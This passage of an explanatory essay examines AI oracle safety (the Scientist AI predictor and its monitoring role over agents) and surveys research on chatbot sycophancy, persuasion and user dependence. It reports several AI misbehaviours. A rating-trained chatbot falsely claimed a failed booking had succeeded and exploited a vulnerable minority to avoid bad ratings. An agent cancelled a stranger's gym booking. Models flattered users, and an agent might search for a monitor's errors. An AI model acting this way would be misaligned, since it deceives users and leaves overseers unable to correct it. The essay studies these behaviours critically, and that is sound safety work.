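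The other weakness is that the check is applied to one answer at a time. Suppose each answer raises the odds of some harm by 0.1%, which most limits would allow. If these effects multiply, 10,000 answers raise the odds about 22,000 times, from one in a million to roughly 2%. A hospital could come to depend on its oracle through many small effects like these. The paper suggests capping the total risk over a limited period, but leaves the details for later.

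### The safety bound

The check relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that consistently underestimated a harm could pass it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its checked answers raises the odds of the chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The paper bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor.

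To do this, it sorts predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Two quantities describe what happens inside the bands:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share in any band.

At every stage of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

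The bands are there because training is supposed to favour accurate predictors. The bound concerns only whether training also favours dangerous predictors among those that are about equally accurate.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at most one predictor in ten million is dangerous in any band before training, and that training makes this share at most 1,000 times larger. The probability of a dangerous predictor is then at most 1,000 × 0.0000001, or one in 10,000. If training could make the share ten million times larger, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability.

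The parts of the argument have different support:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds, if some finite C_bad exists | Proved |
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band (small R_shell) | Argued informally |
| Training does not make them much more common (small C_bad) | Argued informally |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the check | Assumed, and must be checked for each use |

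The paper illustrates how small R_shell might be with a hypothetical chatbot that slowly damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical exchanges each. A predictor checking the replies would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If it had an independent 1% chance of missing the danger each time, the chance of missing it every time would be 10^−20,000.

The paper gives this figure only as a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. Even so, the figure could mislead, because a network's errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had a blind spot for slow harms, it might get all 10,000 exchanges wrong. R_shell would then be about one in 1,000, and a C_bad of 1,000 would make the bound useless. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the rarity could disappear if the dangerous errors lie in directions where many networks have the same loss.

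The paper reports no experiments. It suggests that fine-tuning an existing language model on labelled data with the new objective could provide evidence about the approach, although its own design starts from an untrained network. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had applied the relevant methods only to theories in specialised fields, and that these theories were short enough for a fairly small network to write out. Nobody had yet shown that these methods would scale.

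### Objections to the argument

A network could acquire goals even if training never rewards them. The reply is that a network working towards a harm would have to keep many of its harm estimates too low, which would add to its loss, and nothing in training would steer it towards the particular combination of errors it needed. This reply is good if dangerous predictors are scattered at random among equally accurate ones, but much weaker if the abilities that make a network good at predicting people also tend to give it goals. Training would then favour such networks for their accuracy, and C_bad could be enormous.

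To look for this problem, the paper proposes training many networks, comparing those with similar losses, and checking whether anything visible to the training process predicts which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous networks with similar losses would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

Another objection is that a network may contain information that its answers leave out. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Explainer helps because it has to state the reasons for a prediction, and the predictor has to give each reason a probability. Reasons that don't support the conclusion should make the probabilities inconsistent, which training penalises. But the network might contain information that no statement captures, and the designers claim only a partial solution. An overseer could ask whether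 the database is out of date and get an honest estimate that doesn't reflect a sign of trouble represented somewhere in the network.

The guarantee doesn't cover honest errors, because the bound measures danger using the posterior, which can be wrong when the data are poor. If the data contain no record of a drug harming children with a rare liver condition, the posterior probability of harm may be low, and the check will let the answer through. The predictor that gave the answer isn't dangerous by the paper's definition. Correcting the posterior takes better data, because more computing power only brings a predictor closer to it.

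The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could ask for help with things such as bioweapons and tailored propaganda. The check can block some of these requests, but whoever controls the program can switch the check off.

### The predictor inside an agent

Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and having a program carry out the answers. Even if each answer were an honest prediction, the whole system would choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal, so the predictor's lack of goals would no longer make the system safe.

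The designers would rather use the predictor to supervise agents. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. A separate layer compares these estimates with preset limits and allows the patch, refers it to a person or blocks it.

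An agent can test the predictor harder than ordinary users do. If the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that tries 100,000 different harmful plans can expect about ten to get through. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare depends on their errors being unlikely to fit together by chance, but an agent can search for errors it can use. The safety bound does not cover hostile questions or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues ask that the predictor be at least as capable as the agent it guards, which makes such errors harder to find but does not remove them.

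Lu and Bengio therefore also want other controls. They retell a news report about a man in Australia who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The man asked it to undo the change, but it couldn't. A predictor might have predicted that a stranger would lose a place, but a booking system that checked permissions would have stopped the cancellation even without that warning.

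Developers can also lose the guarantee by training the predictor on the results of its own actions. They may be tempted to do this with an agent, because feedback from real tasks is an obvious way to improve it. The predictor would then learn from the effects of its answers, which the design was meant to prevent.

### No motive to resist, and no motive to help

If the design works, the predictor has no incentive to influence whether its overseers correct it. It would satisfy the 2015 ban on trying to manipulate them without the overseers first having to define manipulation. Its answers could still affect the overseers by accident. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

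Like the causally indifferent oracle, the predictor has no reason to help with its own correction, so it fails the condition about reporting faults. The program around it could do this reporting instead, for instance by querying the predictor every morning about whether the drug database is current and sending the answer to the engineers.

The designers can also protect oversight directly by naming its loss as the harm to avoid. One of the paper's examples is a system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, such as by persuading operators to disable monitoring. The program would then withhold answers that the predictor expects to have this effect.

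With these additions, the predictor and its program could meet much of the 2015 standard, mostly because of the program. The program can be ordinary software that engineers can read, change and stop. If it contains an agent, that agent may have its own reasons to prevent changes, and all four conditions apply to it.

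## How present language models influence the people who ask them

Developers train most of today's chatbots in nearly the opposite way from the Scientist AI. People compare or rate a chatbot's answers, a second model (the *preference model*) learns to predict those ratings, and further training rewards the chatbot for answers that this model scores highly. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* points out that this rewards answers for their effect on the people who evaluate them. Training that favours answers because raters like them is steering, whether or not the chatbot has aims of its own.

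Many chatbots can also search the web or run programs, so they are not pure oracles. But most of the research on how they influence people concerns text alone, and an oracle could write the same text.

### Flattery learned from approval

Researchers call a chatbot *sycophantic* if it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In 2023, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, found that human raters and preference models both sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a truthful one.

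Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 11,587 prompts about things that people had done or were thinking of doing. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. Two thousand of the prompts came from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had voted that the writers of these posts were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. Other prompts described harmful or dishonest plans, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Among replies that took a clear position on such plans, 47% endorsed them.

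The models in that test, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are several generations old. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions, though the company was measuring its own product.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how sycophancy affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had set up one version to take the user's side and another not to. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute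 and read a single reply.

Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person made no significant difference, and neither did a warmer tone. But sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so an oracle's reputation for objectivity could make its flattery more harmful. Warnings may not help much. In a mathematical model published in 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Washington, a sufficiently sycophantic chatbot could draw even an ideally rational user into a false belief. Warning the user in advance did not eliminate the effect.

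In the experiments, the chatbot influenced people's opinions of their own conduct. The experiments alone don't show steering, because the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic on purpose. The evidence that ordinary training produces such steering comes from the 2023 finding about raters.

The participants also never had to decide whether to correct the chatbot, but they did evaluate it. They trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that participants rated the quality of the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher. A company that trained on such ratings would reward the version that did more damage to its users' judgement.

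### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to avoid harmful answers. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models and repeatedly retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

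In one set of conversations, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

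In another set, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and some gave better ratings if the chatbot encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the descriptions of their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An overseer who read 20 of these conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of the users the chatbot had learned to exploit.

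The researchers then tried to prevent these behaviours. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the error, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead.

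Soares and colleagues had warned of something similar, arguing that a penalty for deception would lead a system to look for methods the penalty didn't cover. Here the training process found such a method, and it is unclear whether the model planned anything. When the researchers had a model from the temptation conversations write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and quite often it was openly willing to deceive users for their own good. This is only weak evidence of intent, because written reasoning may not show how a model arrives at its answers.

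All of this is steering, because training selected the answers for their effect on the ratings. The lie about the booking is also manipulation under most of the competing definitions. The booking conversations come closer than any of the other evidence to showing a system that obstructs correction. Nobody in the simulation could shut the chatbot down, so users could correct it only by giving it a bad rating, and it learned to hide the fault that would have led to one.

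How far this applies to real people is uncertain. Williams and colleagues think their simulated ratings are realistic for at least some minorities of users, and the result for the 2% suggests that a minority may be enough. They got similar results with several larger models, but even these were small by today's standards.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that it praised trivial messages extravagantly and had congratulated someone on giving up prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had dismissed concerns that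 some of its testers raised before the release.

OpenAI corrected the model despite its flattery, and users helped by complaining. But they complained because the flattery was so obvious. If the update had flattered only the 2% of users who liked it most, far fewer people would have noticed the problem.

### Users who hand over their judgement

Laboratory experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and two other institutions looked for them in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read and classified the conversations, and the researchers worked from summaries.

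They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace her values with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her own values. In severe cases, for example, Claude agreed with a user who believed he was the target of a conspiracy, passed moral judgement on a user's partner, or wrote messages that a user then sent word for word. Conversations with a severe risk of distorting beliefs were the most common of the three, at 0.076% of all conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily.

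Milder cases were much more common when people asked about their personal lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These figures mostly measure what could happen, because the researchers couldn't see what people did afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some people wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, because it didn't sound like them. The true rates are probably higher, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

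The study is good evidence that users hand over decisions, and some evidence that this influences them. It does not show that Claude was steering them. Users usually asked for the verdict or the script themselves, and in the conversations about conspiracies, they often already held the belief and asked Claude to confirm it. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with chatbots, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tend to continue when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may keep people talking, but people with strong delusions may also be more likely both to get agreement and to keep talking.

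The ratings are more relevant to correction. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower when users had actually acted against their values, but it was still above average when they had come to believe something false. This is plausibly because a person who regrets sending a message knows something went wrong, while a person who has just become convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful. Ratings therefore help developers find mistakes that users recognise, but they can also reward mistakes that users don't notice.

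Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This selection hardly changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. The preference model was better than raw user ratings would have been, since it did not strongly favour such answers, but it did little to discourage them.

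Handing over judgement most endangers correction when an overseer does it. An overseer who lets the system decide whether its faults matter is unlikely to stay vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense. The researchers first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, so they could easily have missed an engineer who simply believed what a model told him about its own performance. The low rate for software development therefore may not mean that engineers rarely hand over their judgement.

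### Persuasion compared with skilled people

In the studies so far, nobody asked the models to influence people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive models can be when asked to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, the persuader tried to change the person's opinion of a UK policy. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

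| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They then shifted opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

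The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage but was still exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters, who are among the best in the world. This result is relevant to oracles that can give only short answers.

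The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinions better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also very poor at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An overseer who relies on her own impression of an oracle's honesty might do no better, although she would know more about the subject than most participants did. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0).

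In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

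This is reassuring about people's long-term opinions but much less so about whether they will correct an oracle. If the dosing oracle's overseer planned to retrain it on Monday, she only has to stay persuaded until then to postpone the retraining. If nobody raises it again, the oracle stays as it is even after she has forgotten why she agreed.

In the experiments, models steered people deliberately, but on the researchers' instructions, so the results show what models can do and little about what an oracle would do if people simply asked it questions. Whether the persuasion was manipulation depends on the definition. Much of it consisted of giving people information, which is usually a legitimate way to change someone's mind, but some of that information was false. Either way, a person who changes her mind about immigration or gives 20 pence more to charity has not been prevented from correcting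 anything. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but did not test it.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether a model's answers change anyone's decision to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. The shutdown tests on agents didn't measure this either, because the models in them had nobody to persuade.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give some participants a model with a serious fault and others a sound one, and let them question it before deciding whether to retrain it. They could then compare these decisions with those of people who had seen the complete test results. If the participants who questioned the faulty model chose not to retrain it more often, its answers would be getting in the way of correction.

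That alone would show influence but not steering. To test for steering, the researchers could tell the model in half of the conversations that the decision was about itself, and in the other half that it was about a different model with the same record. If the model described the record more favourably when its own retraining was at stake, a general habit of putting the good news first could not explain the difference.

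### The developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *constitution* instructs Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs ChatGPT to avoid empty validation. Either rule would forbid a model from calling a mediocre short story brilliant.

Anthropic and OpenAI offer different tests for manipulation. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example by concealing relevant facts or emphasising some viewpoints over others.

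Both tests would catch the dosing oracle if it left out the children's error rate to avoid being retrained. Neither would catch it if it left out the rate because training had taught it to be brief, since it would have no agenda and nothing embarrassing to disclose. OpenAI's examples are more useful here than its general rule, because an overseer can check whether a report omits a relevant fact without knowing why it was omitted.

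For the same reason, it is hard to prevent sycophancy with rules like these, so developers also have to change what training rewards and measure the results. Developers' rules can also influence people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could sway public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic deals with correction separately from manipulation. It asks Claude to tell the people responsible for it about safety-relevant matters without waiting to be asked, and not to undermine their ability to adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems. The first request resembles the duty in the 2015 conditions to report faults. So Anthropic does not treat a ban on manipulating users as enough, even though Claude mostly answers questions.
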